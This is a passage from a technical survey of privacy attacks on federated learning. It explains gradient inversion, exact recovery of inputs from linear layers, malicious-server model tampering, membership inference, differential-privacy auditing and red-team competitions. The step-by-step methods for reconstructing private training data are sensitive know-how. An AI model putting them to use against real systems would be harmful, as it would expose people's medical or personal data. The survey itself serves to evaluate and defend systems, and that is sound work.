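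A determined attacker would also abandon methods that don't work. If DBA failed under random selection, an attacker with the same ten clients could use a computed trigger instead. It is therefore safer to judge a defence by the strongest attack against it than by its average result. In BackFed's test on photographs, the strongest attack succeeds 100% of the time against plain averaging, the median and Krum, and 64.5% of the time against RLR. The 100% figures come from IBA, so they include any success its patterns could achieve without poisoning.

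Unrealistic access and unrealistically weak attackers affect different systems and attacks by different amounts, so they don't cancel each other out. Separating their effects would take four sets of runs on the same split of data across clients, testing both scheduled and random client selection with a standard attack and with one tuned against the defence. Neither BackFed nor TFLlib reports this comparison. A red team can run it for its own system, using the real number of clients per round and enough random seeds to distinguish a weak attack from an unlucky one.

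## Experiments that recover training data from updates

In most experiments on recovering training data, the attacker is the server, which holds both the model and the clients' updates.

### Guessing an input until its gradient matches

Anyone who has the model can compute the gradient that a particular picture would produce. Gradient inversion uses this to search for the picture behind a gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, set out the basic method:

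1. The attacker starts with random noise as a guess at the picture, and a random guess at its label.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that the guess would produce.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the one the client sent.
4. The attacker changes the guess slightly, in the direction that shortens the distance.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two gradients nearly match.

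If $x$ and $y$ are the client's picture and label, $x'$ and $y'$ the guesses, and $L$ the model's error, the attacker is solving

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \lVert \nabla_w L(x',y') - \nabla_w L(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $w$ to fit the data. Here the parameters stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the data.

Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly exact copies of images from four datasets, including one of faces. They also used gradients from the language model BERT to recover three sentences from a conference website almost word for word. The image experiments favoured the attacker because the network had random parameters and the researchers had replaced the parts that make its gradients change abruptly.

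Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, compared the directions of the two gradients and ignored their sizes:

$$\min_{x'} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x',y),\, \nabla_w L(x,y)\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x',y)\rVert\,\lVert \nabla_w L(x,y)\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. Gradients shrink as a model learns, so their size mostly reflects the stage of training, while their direction still depends on the picture. The last term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search away from noisy images.

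The table gives the average quality, in decibels, of 100 reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures. Ten more decibels means the average squared error is ten times smaller.

| Network | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, random parameters | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, random parameters | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older attack was far better on the kind of network it was designed for but failed completely on a trained ResNet, a common type of image network. The new objective was only part of the reason, because the two attacks also used different search algorithms. In a separate test by Geiping and colleagues, going back to the old algorithm lowered reconstruction quality by 15 decibels, compared with 5 decibels for going back to the old objective.

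### An exact answer from a single layer

For some layers the attacker doesn't need to search. In a linear layer, each neuron $i$ multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $W_i$ and adds a bias $b_i$, giving $z_i = W_i x + b_i$. The gradients for one example are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

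Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the input $x$, provided the bias gradient isn't zero. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the bias gradient is −0.4. The weight gradient is then (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36), and dividing it by −0.4 returns the input exactly.

With two examples, the division returns a weighted average of the inputs. If the second input is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and contributes −0.1 to the bias gradient, the result is (0.32, 0.42, 0.78), which is 80% of the first input plus 20% of the second.

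Geiping and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the input to such a linear layer wherever it sits in the network. In image networks, the linear layer usually comes at the end, so the division gives the attacker the network's internal summary of the picture, and the attacker still has to search for the picture itself.

An attacker can also recover the label from the last layer's gradient. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that this always works on a single example's gradient if the model is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the third is correct. The last layer's bias gradients are then 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, and only the correct label's is negative. Leaking a diagnosis is serious even if the attacker never sees the scan.

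### When reconstruction works in simulation

*SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), tested several attacks under a wide range of conditions. On ResNet-18, the attacks worked well for pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Larger batches and pictures give the attacker more unknowns. A batch of 100 colour pictures at 224 by 224 pixels contains about 15 million numbers, more than ResNet-18's 11.7 million parameters, so at least two different batches must produce exactly the same gradient.

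Average reconstruction quality can hide the people who are worst affected. Geiping and colleagues attacked the averaged gradient of 100 small pictures. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the best five clearly showed their subjects. A test should therefore report the best reconstructions as well as the average.

The number of local training steps also affects how well attacks recover training data. The table shows results from Du and colleagues for an attack that adjusts pixels directly. The scores are LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look. Du and colleagues treat any image scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

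| Local steps | 4 pictures (CIFAR-10) | 8 pictures (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, found that 100 local steps did not worsen their reconstruction. Their client took every step on the same single picture with a very low learning rate, so the model's weights hardly changed, and the attacker replayed every step. In this table, the attacker instead treated the whole update as one gradient.

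In Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, knowing the client's settings made almost no difference to the attack. After ten mini-batches, the LPIPS was 0.143 with the settings and 0.145 without them. Yet the paper says an attacker without the settings is much less effective, and knowing them should help an attacker replay the client's steps. The settings may not help, or the attack may have used them poorly. Ten steps is also few compared with the 313 that a hospital with 10,000 scans, in batches of 32, would take in a single pass over its data.

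Models also leak less training data as they improve. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, reconstruction quality stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. A red team should therefore attack updates from the first few rounds as well as later ones.

### Normalisation and newer networks

Many image networks contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clients may send running averages of these statistics along with their updates. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) write in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier attacks were impractical when clients updated the statistics during training. They designed an attack that works in that case.

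*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the running averages to recover a batch's statistics. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it to the client. If the average was 2.00 before training and 2.30 afterwards, the batch's value was 10 × 2.30 − 9 × 2.00 = 5.00. This calculation is exact if the client takes one step. The attacker can then search for pictures that would produce the same statistics.

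Even with this help, reconstruction depended on small design choices. It succeeded on a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution but failed on one that normalises afterwards. The second version became vulnerable when clients normalised with fixed statistics instead of the batch's own.

Valadi and colleagues then attacked five newer networks at 224 by 224 pixels. They gave the attacker the correct label and an update from one training step on one picture. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. Adding a second picture to the batch reduced its similarity score from 0.39 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical, and left mostly noise. Two other networks scored 0.34 although their reconstructions showed only vague colours, so testers should look at the reconstructions as well as the scores.

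These results come from one picture per setting, and Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. The researchers also did not test attackers who have a model of what the client's pictures are likely to look like. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed that an image generator can serve as this model, and that an attacker without a suitable generator can train one from the gradients of successive rounds. But a generator also adds plausible detail that was not in the original picture. Du and colleagues reconstructed the outlines of clocks but not the correct time, and their generator did worse on kinds of pictures it hadn't seen in training.

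Decisions about real projects depend on this evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' information, and the project went no further. We can't judge from the experiments on photographs whether the regulator was right, because the pilot used tables of patient records.

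### Text and language-model adapters

Text is harder to reconstruct by gradual adjustment because there is nothing halfway between two words. Zhu and colleagues instead adjusted the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then looked up the word closest to each list.

DAGER, an attack from 2024, avoids the search by using the fact that a linear layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The gradient therefore contains only directions that those inputs can produce, and the attacker checks which words in the vocabulary have representations that fit within those directions. *SOMP* (2026) credits DAGER with exact reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as nearly perfect for small vocabularies but says that checking every word is very slow.

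LoRA, which trains a small addition to a fixed model, limits this method. With a width, or "rank", of 8, the gradient of one LoRA matrix has at most 8 independent directions, too few to represent a sentence of 16 different words. *MineGrad* (2026) confirms that DAGER performs much worse on texts of length 16 when the rank is below 16. The paper's own attack, tested on BERT with 100 simulated users, also recovers more at higher ranks and less from longer texts. A red team should test with the rank and text length planned for the real system.

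The same shortage of information affects pictures. One adapted matrix in the earlier LoRA example has 65,536 trainable parameters, fewer than the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture. A model with adapters on many matrices gives the attacker more values to use. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses a pretrained image generator to make up for the missing information.

Du and colleagues doubt that inversion will work on large language models, partly because GPT-3's training used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens (words or parts of words). But GPT-3 was trained from scratch, and a clinic that fine-tunes a model on short notes might use batches of only eight notes.

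Recovered text is also difficult to score. Du and colleagues argue that recovering "the cat is on the hat" instead of "the cat is on the mat" leaks little because the meaning has changed. But an attacker who gets one word wrong in a medical note may still have the patient's name. Testers could put invented names and phone numbers in the training text and count how many the attack recovers exactly.

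### Servers that alter the model

The attacks described so far need only an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server can also send out a model designed to make updates leak training data. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding a small module to the model lets the server obtain exact copies of users' data, even from large batches.

The module contains a linear layer whose neurons all measure the same feature, such as brightness, but respond above different thresholds. Suppose a client trains on pictures A, B and C, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

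| Neuron | Responds above | Pictures in its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.4 | B, C |
| 3 | 0.7 | C |

Subtracting neuron 2's gradients from neuron 1's leaves only A's contribution. The server then divides the weight part by the bias part, as in the single-example case, and gets A exactly. Subtracting neuron 3's gradients from neuron 2's gives B in the same way, and neuron 3 alone gives C. The subtraction works because the module's next layer treats all the neurons alike, so each picture contributes equally to every neuron it activates.

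The attack fails for two pictures that fall in the same interval between thresholds. With $k$ equally likely intervals and $N$ pictures, the chance that a given picture is alone in its interval is $(1-1/k)^{N-1}$. For 64 pictures and 1,000 intervals, this is 94%, so averaging over a batch gives little protection.

Secure aggregation gives limited protection because the same subtraction works on a sum. If ten hospitals each take one step on 64 scans, a given scan has a 53% chance of being alone in its interval. The server could then recover the scan, but wouldn't know which hospital it came from. With 1,000 phones and 64 pictures each, almost no picture would be alone in its interval. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack from 2024 gives each client different components, which keeps the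 clients' gradients distinguishable within the sum.

Clients normally know which layers the model should have, so they can easily spot an extra module. Later attacks change only the parameter values. A simple example from Geiping and colleagues swaps two labels' parameters in the final layer. The model then appears badly wrong about pictures it had learned, which makes their gradients larger and easier to invert. In SEER, the server trains the model together with a secret decoder so that the update preserves one picture per batch, such as an unusually dark one. Geminio lets the server describe the target pictures in words, for example "human faces", and trains the model to produce large gradients for pictures that match.

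### How clients might notice

Carletti and colleagues designed three checks that a client can run on its own:

- It looks for neurons with nearly identical weights, or biases in perfect order, both of which are very unlikely after ordinary training.
- It compares the new model's errors on its own data with those of the model it trained last time. Altered models often do much worse.
- It compares the sizes of the gradients from the two models, because SEER makes them unusually small.

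Carletti and colleagues tested the checks in Flower with 10 and 100 clients and four recent attacks. The checks caught every altered model in all 22 set-ups. They describe the false alarm rates as very low, but in one set-up with 10 clients the rate was 33.9%, or about 68 false alarms per client over 200 rounds. More cautious settings reduced the rate to 4.1%, which is still about 8 false alarms per client.

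*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a similar check of the parameters before training and argues that such attacks aren't a serious threat to practical systems once clients use it. The results from Carletti and colleagues support that view for existing attacks run with their original settings, but don't cover an attacker who knows about the checks and trains the altered model to pass them. A red team can test for such an attacker by adding the checks to the attack's training objective.

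In these tests, the server sent the altered model only to its victims and the normal one to everyone else. Clients that can communicate with each other could detect this by comparing hashes of the models they received.

### Membership inference

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it. If the model was trained on patients at an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

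A server that sees a client's update can test whether the client trained on a particular record. It computes the gradient the record would produce and checks whether the update points in a similar direction. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers trained a classifier on gradients to do this and to detect whether a batch contained records with a certain property.

An attacker who has only the finished model can guess whether an example was in the training data, because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. Other clients and customers can therefore try this too. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also describes attacks that recover whole training examples from finished models, including text from GPT-2.

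To simulate membership inference, the tester trains on half of a dataset (the members), holds out the other half (the non-members), and uses the attack to predict which half each record came from. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the attack. Suppose an attack on 500 members and 500 non-members correctly identifies 25 members and labels everyone else a non-member. Its accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than chance, but it has exposed 25 people with no false alarms. Reports should give the share of members found at a low false alarm rate, such as 1%.

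### Why a failed attack proves little

A reconstruction can fail because the update doesn't contain enough information or because the attack was poor. Du and colleagues demonstrate the second case on the image network GoogLeNet. Reconstructions from the whole gradient had an LPIPS of 0.20, which they consider unrecognisable. Using only the gradient of one early block, with 2.27% of the parameters, improved the LPIPS to 0.09. The whole gradient includes that block's gradient, so the first attack failed to use information it already had.

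Valadi and colleagues found that insufficient numerical precision was an even simpler cause of failure. On the object detector YOLOv8-nano, the quantity the attack minimises varied by only about one part in ten billion. The attack produced a blank image at the computer's usual precision but recovered faint structure at double precision.

They also developed a check that uses the tester's knowledge of the true picture. It moves from random noise towards that picture in small steps and compares each step with random ones of the same length. If random steps often bring the gradients closer together, an attacker starting from noise has little to guide the search towards the picture. The check takes much less computing time than a full attack, but it isn't conclusive. Two networks passed it and still resisted reconstruction, and at 224 by 224 pixels it couldn't distinguish vulnerable networks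 from resistant ones.

Defences can fail later for the same reason. Du and colleagues found that rounding each number in the update to 2 bits stopped three attacks and lowered accuracy by no more than 5% in one test. The three didn't include the attack from *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model on other data to turn compressed gradients back into inputs and had already broken several defences based on compressing gradients. Geiping and colleagues warn that an attack's failure with default settings doesn't guarantee security, and conclude that only differential privacy can.

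### What secure aggregation and differential privacy guarantee

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a 2021 paper, suggests that secure aggregation would presumably stop eavesdroppers completely. But a server that takes part in the protocol could run nine fake clients in a group of ten, then subtract their updates from the sum to get the only real one. A test can check whether the system refuses to add up updates from too few clients, whether it blocks fake clients, and whether individual updates appear in the server's logs, but it can't prove that the cryptography is sound.

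Secure aggregation also doesn't protect against leaks from the finished model. CDEI calls protecting the updates "input privacy" and protecting the finished model "output privacy", for which it recommends differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes $S$,

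$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the outcome would have been almost as likely without that person. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The definition directly limits membership inference. If $S$ is the set of outcomes that make an attacker answer "member", then

$$\text{share of members found} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false alarm rate} + \delta$$

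The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged, which gives a second limit that matters when $\varepsilon$ is large. Each row of the table uses the tighter limit and ignores $\delta$. The last column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members.

| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attacker can find with 1% false alarms | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
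| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits hold for every possible attack. At an $\varepsilon$ of 8 they guarantee almost nothing, although actual attacks may be much less successful than the limits allow.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. For a keyboard, it should cover everything on one phone. For a group of hospitals, it should cover all of one patient's records, because a guarantee for single records would be too weak for a patient who has 20.

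A common way to protect whole clients is to clip each update to a maximum size and add random noise to the sum. If the maximum size is 1 and the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 1,000 phones reduces the noise to 0.001, but averaging over ten hospitals only reduces it to 0.1. An update of size 1 spread evenly over a million parameters changes each by 0.001, so the hospitals' noise would be 100 times larger than each change. Small groups therefore lose much more accuracy for the same protection. Each round adds to the total $\varepsilon$.

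The privacy guarantee depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the guarantee protects against people who see the model but not against a server that reads the updates first. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, the guarantee also protects against the server, but the model is less accurate than if the server added the noise. Clients can also each add a small share of the noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only a sum with enough noise in it.

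Adding noise to gradients doesn't by itself guarantee differential privacy. Zhu and colleagues added noise without clipping the gradients, so no $\varepsilon$ can be calculated. Noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% without stopping their attack. Raising the variance to 0.01 stopped the attack but lowered accuracy to 45.3%.

### Auditing with planted examples

A mistake in the code, such as adding the noise before clipping, can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee without any visible sign. An audit can find such mistakes by measuring actual leakage:

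1. The tester makes up a set of unusual examples, called canaries, such as sentences containing random numbers.
2. The tester randomly adds half of them to the training data and keeps the rest out.
3. After training, the tester runs a membership inference attack on all of them.
4. The tester counts how many of the planted canaries the attack found and how many of the others it wrongly flagged.

Rearranging the limit on membership inference turns these counts into an estimate of the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could explain them:

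$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{share of planted canaries found} - \delta}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose the attack flags 100 of 500 planted canaries and 5 of 500 others. The rates are 20% and 1%, and the natural log of their ratio is about 3.0. To allow for chance, the tester should use the low end of the plausible range for the first rate, about 17%, and the high end for the second, about 2.3%, which lowers the result to about 2.0. If the operator had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, that would be strong evidence of an error in the code or the calculation. This arithmetic treats the canaries as independent, but canaries in the same training run can affect one another, so the tester should repeat the training or use a method that allows for this.

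The canary has to match the unit that the guarantee protects. To audit protection for whole phones, the tester has to plant whole simulated clients, because one odd sentence on an otherwise ordinary phone would test a weaker guarantee. The tester should also give the attacker everything the threat model allows, such as the model from every round instead of only the last one.

A low estimate doesn't confirm the claimed $\varepsilon$, since a better attack might find more canaries. The number of canaries also limits the estimate. With 500 planted and 500 kept out, even a perfect attack can demonstrate an $\varepsilon$ of only about 4.9 at 95% confidence, so an audit of this size can't disprove a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8.

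## Red-team exercises run as competitions

In a competition, people attack systems that somebody else designed and wants to defend, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. The main public example in federated learning is a pair of prize challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which the British and American governments ran in parallel from July 2022 to March 2023. "Blue teams" built federated-learning systems, and "red teams" attacked the best of them. NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* gives the combined prize pool as $1.6 million.

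### The systems under attack

The blue teams wrote papers describing their designs in phase 1 and implemented the designs as working software in phase 2. DrivenData, the company that hosted the competition, then trained and tested each system in a simulated federation. Teams could choose one or both of two tasks, which used synthetic data.

In the pandemic task, the model had to predict who would become infected in a simulated population of more than 7 million people in Virginia. In the financial task, it had to detect suspicious payments in synthetic transactions supplied by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks.

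In the financial task, the messaging network held the payments and the banks held information about the accounts, so the parties had to combine different facts about the same transaction. This is called vertical federated learning, and it differs from the federated learning described so far, in which each client holds complete records about different people. Plain FedAvg doesn't handle the vertical setup, and most blue teams designed their own cryptographic protocols.

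Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven American teams completed the financial task and four completed the pandemic task. The judges sent four of the financial systems and three of the pandemic systems to the red teams. NIST's *Competition Rules* (2022) allowed up to nine to advance and offered $175,000 for systems that worked on both tasks. No winners are listed in that category.

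The judges based the final ranking on the red teams' results, accuracy, efficiency and ease of use. The American pandemic task had three finalists and three prizes, so a prize there doesn't show that a system withstood attack, although an attack could change who received $100,000 and who received $25,000.

### What the red teams received

DrivenData's *Problem Description* lists the material for the British red teams. From December 2022 they could study the blue teams' papers and sample data. In February 2023 each red team received up to five systems to attack, with:

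- the source code and the software environment needed to run it
- all the trained models and their predictions on test data
- the test data, divided among the clients as in the original runs
- a recording of everything the clients and the server sent one another during training.

This is more than most real attackers would have. The recording gave a red team the same view as an honest-but-curious server, or someone listening on every connection. To act as a malicious participant, a team could change the code and run the training again. DrivenData let each team choose its own attacker role, and each team had to explain in its report what the attack assumed and how realistic it was. Qi writes that the American teams could also try white-box attacks, which use knowledge of the system's internals, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs.

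Red teams had little time. According to DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the British attack period lasted three weeks, so a team attacking five systems had about four days for each. The American rules allowed just over two weeks.

British teams had to submit working attack code and a report of at most four pages for each system. The report had to name the privacy claims under test, describe the attack, give evidence of its effect and suggest remedies. Judges scored it out of 100 and averaged each team's scores across its systems.

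| Criterion | Points | What the judges asked |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 40 | How completely does the attack break or test the privacy claims? |
| Applicability | 30 | How realistic is it, and how hard in a real deployment? |
| Generalisability | 20 | Would it work on other systems? |
| Innovation | 10 | How far does it advance the state of the art? |

These weights favour general attacks over bugs. A team that exposes all of a system's data through a coding mistake that no other system shares could score 40 + 30 + 0 + 0 = 70. Another team that exposes half of the data with a new method that works on many systems could score 20 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 80. The higher score makes sense for a government that wants to advance the field, but the system's owner would probably worry more about the coding mistake.

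### What the attacks found

The table lists the winners, with the American teams in order of rank. The British blue teams shared a single ranking across both tasks.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Blue teams, financial crime | Scarlet Pets, PPMLHuskies, ILLIDAN Lab | University of Cambridge and STARLIT (joint first), Featurespace (fourth) |
| Blue teams, pandemic | puffle, MusCAT, ZS_RDE_AI | Faculty (third) |
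| Red teams | ETH SRI, Entmoot, Blackbird Labs | Trūata |

The organisers had planned three British red-team prizes worth £90,000 in total, but DrivenData lists only Trūata's first place in the results.

ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, gave the most informative summary of its attacks. In the financial task, it targeted a flag that banks attach to accounts to mark them as normal or abnormal. It reports attacks that recovered this flag with near-perfect accuracy and would work on many systems.

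ETH SRI hasn't published the method, but an example shows why a secret with two possible values is hard to protect. Suppose the messaging network knows everything about a payment except the flag, and the fraud model would score it 0.2 for a normal account and 0.9 for an abnormal one. If the network sees a score of 0.9, it knows the flag, however well the bank encrypted it.

"Near-perfect accuracy" also needs a baseline, which the summary doesn't give. If 1% of accounts were abnormal, guessing "normal" every time would be 99% accurate.

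In the pandemic task, ETH SRI instead questioned whether the systems were useful. It reports that the federated models predicted infections no better than models each site trained alone, which are more private because the sites share nothing. This is a serious finding even though no data leaked, because participants would be accepting a privacy risk for no benefit.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), two members of the group, write in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that the team first worked out what each task required, which parties took part, and what the designers claimed. It then looked for mismatches between these before writing attacks. Many systems were flawed because their designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties interacted. The team also ran general-purpose attacks, including its own TabLeak, which recovers tabular data from model updates.

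Dekoninck and Dimitrov write that they "managed to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated", but they don't say how many systems they tested. "Compromise" seems to include showing that a system wasn't worth using, as well as breaching privacy, because they also call some of the systems relatively secure and explain that some of their reports dealt mainly with poor usefulness.

The other American winners each published only a one-paragraph summary, without saying which attacks succeeded. Entmoot was a single doctor, Anthony Cardillo, who traced the source code looking for subtle mistakes in how the blue teams had implemented sound cryptography. The three members of Blackbird Labs imitated a profit-motivated criminal and searched for signals that would let them recover the unencrypted data.

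A team of six data scientists from Trūata, an Irish privacy software company, examined four systems. Jacob (2023), in *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place at the international Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, reports that the team simulated realistic attacks and found "several areas of potential weakness", but doesn't describe them.

The full attack reports don't appear to have been published. The American red teams had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Dekoninck and Dimitrov give as the reason they can't go into detail, so outsiders can't tell which systems leaked data, how much they leaked, or whether an attack changed the final ranking. NIST links to the code released by six of the American blue teams. A new red team could attack those systems again, but it couldn't compare its findings with the original ones. *Starlit* (2024) describes a system for detecting financial fraud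 that has the same name as the joint British winner.

### Lessons from the organisers and teams

In 2024, the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (formerly CDEI) published *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a set of interviews with winners of the challenges that offers some general lessons. Michael Fenton of Trūata says that small but critical flaws in the overall design can cause privacy breaches in most of the systems his company has seen. He blames the habit of adding privacy features to existing software to save time and money. His company sells privacy assessments, and he gives no count, but his account agrees with ETH SRI's findings.

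Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics says that it is easier to design a new federated-learning system than to red-team it. Each system is custom-built and has many components, so testers have to examine every component afresh. He expects red-teaming to become easier as standard protocols emerge, as they did for online commerce. The category for systems that could do both tasks had no winners, which suggests that such protocols were still far off in 2023.

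Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool also note that researchers have no formal way to express different threat models, which makes it hard to compare two defences that assume different attackers. The competition had the same problem, because each red team chose its own assumptions and the judges had no formal method for weighing them.

### Poisoning was not part of the test

The red teams tested only privacy. Nobody earned points for corrupting a model, and the organisers measured accuracy with honest clients. A system could therefore have won first prize even if one hostile bank could ruin its fraud detector or plant a backdoor that let certain payments through.

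At least one finalist still claimed some protection against model poisoning. ZS_RDE_AI, which came third in the American pandemic task, wrote that its clients encrypted their updates to counter it. Encryption can stop an outsider from altering an update on its way to the server, but a hostile client can still encrypt and send a poisoned update. The encryption may even help that client hide, as secure aggregation can. A red team with permission to poison the model could have tested the claim quickly.

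TU Darmstadt's *AI Coding Challenge on Security and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a much smaller event that did cover poisoning, a one-day workshop on 15 February 2024. Participants heard an introduction to attacks and defences in the morning, then worked through 15 programming tasks in which they built a federated-learning system, attacked it and defended it. The last task was to defeat Krum. The first participant to make progress on it reached a 40% attack success rate and raised it above 80% by the end of the day.

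This training exercise shows that someone can learn to get past Krum, a well-known defence, in a few hours. It is weak evidence of Krum's strength in a real deployment, because the organisers don't report the data, the share of hostile clients or the success rate without Krum. The exercise also had a known solution, and nobody was defending the system.

### NIST's genomics exercise of 2025

NIST ran a narrower privacy competition from March to July 2025 and has published far more of its results. The goal was to find out how well differential privacy protects genetic data when the central server is hostile (NIST, 2025). Participants attacked models trained on soybean genes and later on dog genes, which stood in for human ones. For each species, the two tasks were membership inference and reconstructing the genes behind a model update.

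According to NIST's *Submit*, participants uploaded a file of predictions, and NIST returned an accuracy score for each privacy level. They didn't examine anyone's system for flaws. A team could make three attempts before each leaderboard update, and only its best one counted.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes a leading entry for the soybean membership problem. Four clients had each trained a model to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 plants. Bertoli combined seven ready-made membership attacks with the model's error on each plant, and trained the combination on one client whose training plants NIST had revealed. This amounts to assuming that the client colludes with the server.

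| | No added noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoli's attack | 53% (39 plants) | 38% (28) | 25% (18) |
| Best other entry | 30% (22) | 29% (21) | 27% (20) |

Bertoli estimates that random guessing would score about 26%. With only 73 plants, chance moves a score by about 5 percentage points, and the best of three random attempts would average about 30%. Every score in the table except Bertoli's first two is therefore consistent with guessing.

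He concludes that an ε of 10 largely removes the leak. But the formal guarantee provides almost no protection at that level, so his result shows only that these attacks failed.

NIST's own conclusion is less favourable to differential privacy. In the *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), Christine Task of Knexus Research reports that the best membership attack had an 80% success rate against the most vulnerable client. The strongest attacks worked about equally well with ε at 10, with ε at 200 and with no noise. This is hard to reconcile with the fall from 53% to 25% in Bertoli's results. The leaderboard scores cover all the clients, so one client might leak heavily without changing the total much. However, Task doesn't name the attack behind the 80%.

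In both accounts, the noise added for protection made the models much worse. Task's team found that as they added noise, the models stopped working before the membership attacks did. Bertoli ran a separate 50-round simulation, in which accuracy was about 93% without noise, 80% to 85% at an ε of 200, and 16% to 47% at an ε of 10, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Differential privacy is especially hard to apply to genetic data, because each record has thousands or millions of values and a hospital may have only 50 patients with a given condition. The exercise also made membership inference easier than it might be in practice. Each client trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, which makes memorisation more likely, and the attacker could query each client's model separately. Secure aggregation would have hidden those models from the server.

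### Scoring a reconstructed genome

In the reconstruction problem, an attacker can "recover" most of an individual's genes without looking at the update, because those genes match a publicly known reference. NIST therefore gave extra credit for recovering about 30 genes that vary widely and are enough to identify more than 80% of the individuals in the data.

Another problem was that the software stored each gene as four digits, one of them 1 and the others 0. Someone who guessed all zeros would get 75% of the digits right without learning anything. When NIST gave credit for correct zeros, the attacks' accuracy was close to the share of zeros in the data. On the identifying soybean genes, their accuracy was below 10% at every noise level.

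That low figure partly reflected weak attacks. For the dog data, NIST gave the problem separately to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Both used the rule that each gene has exactly one 1, reduced the number of values to search for, and reached up to 40%. Guesses about whether an update came from data that included a hound were still no better than chance.

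One participant, "m00c0w", also used AI, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the problem statement and NIST's background material. NIST calls the resulting attack highly successful. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have probably further reduced the skill needed to enter such a competition.

### Competitions compared with benchmarks

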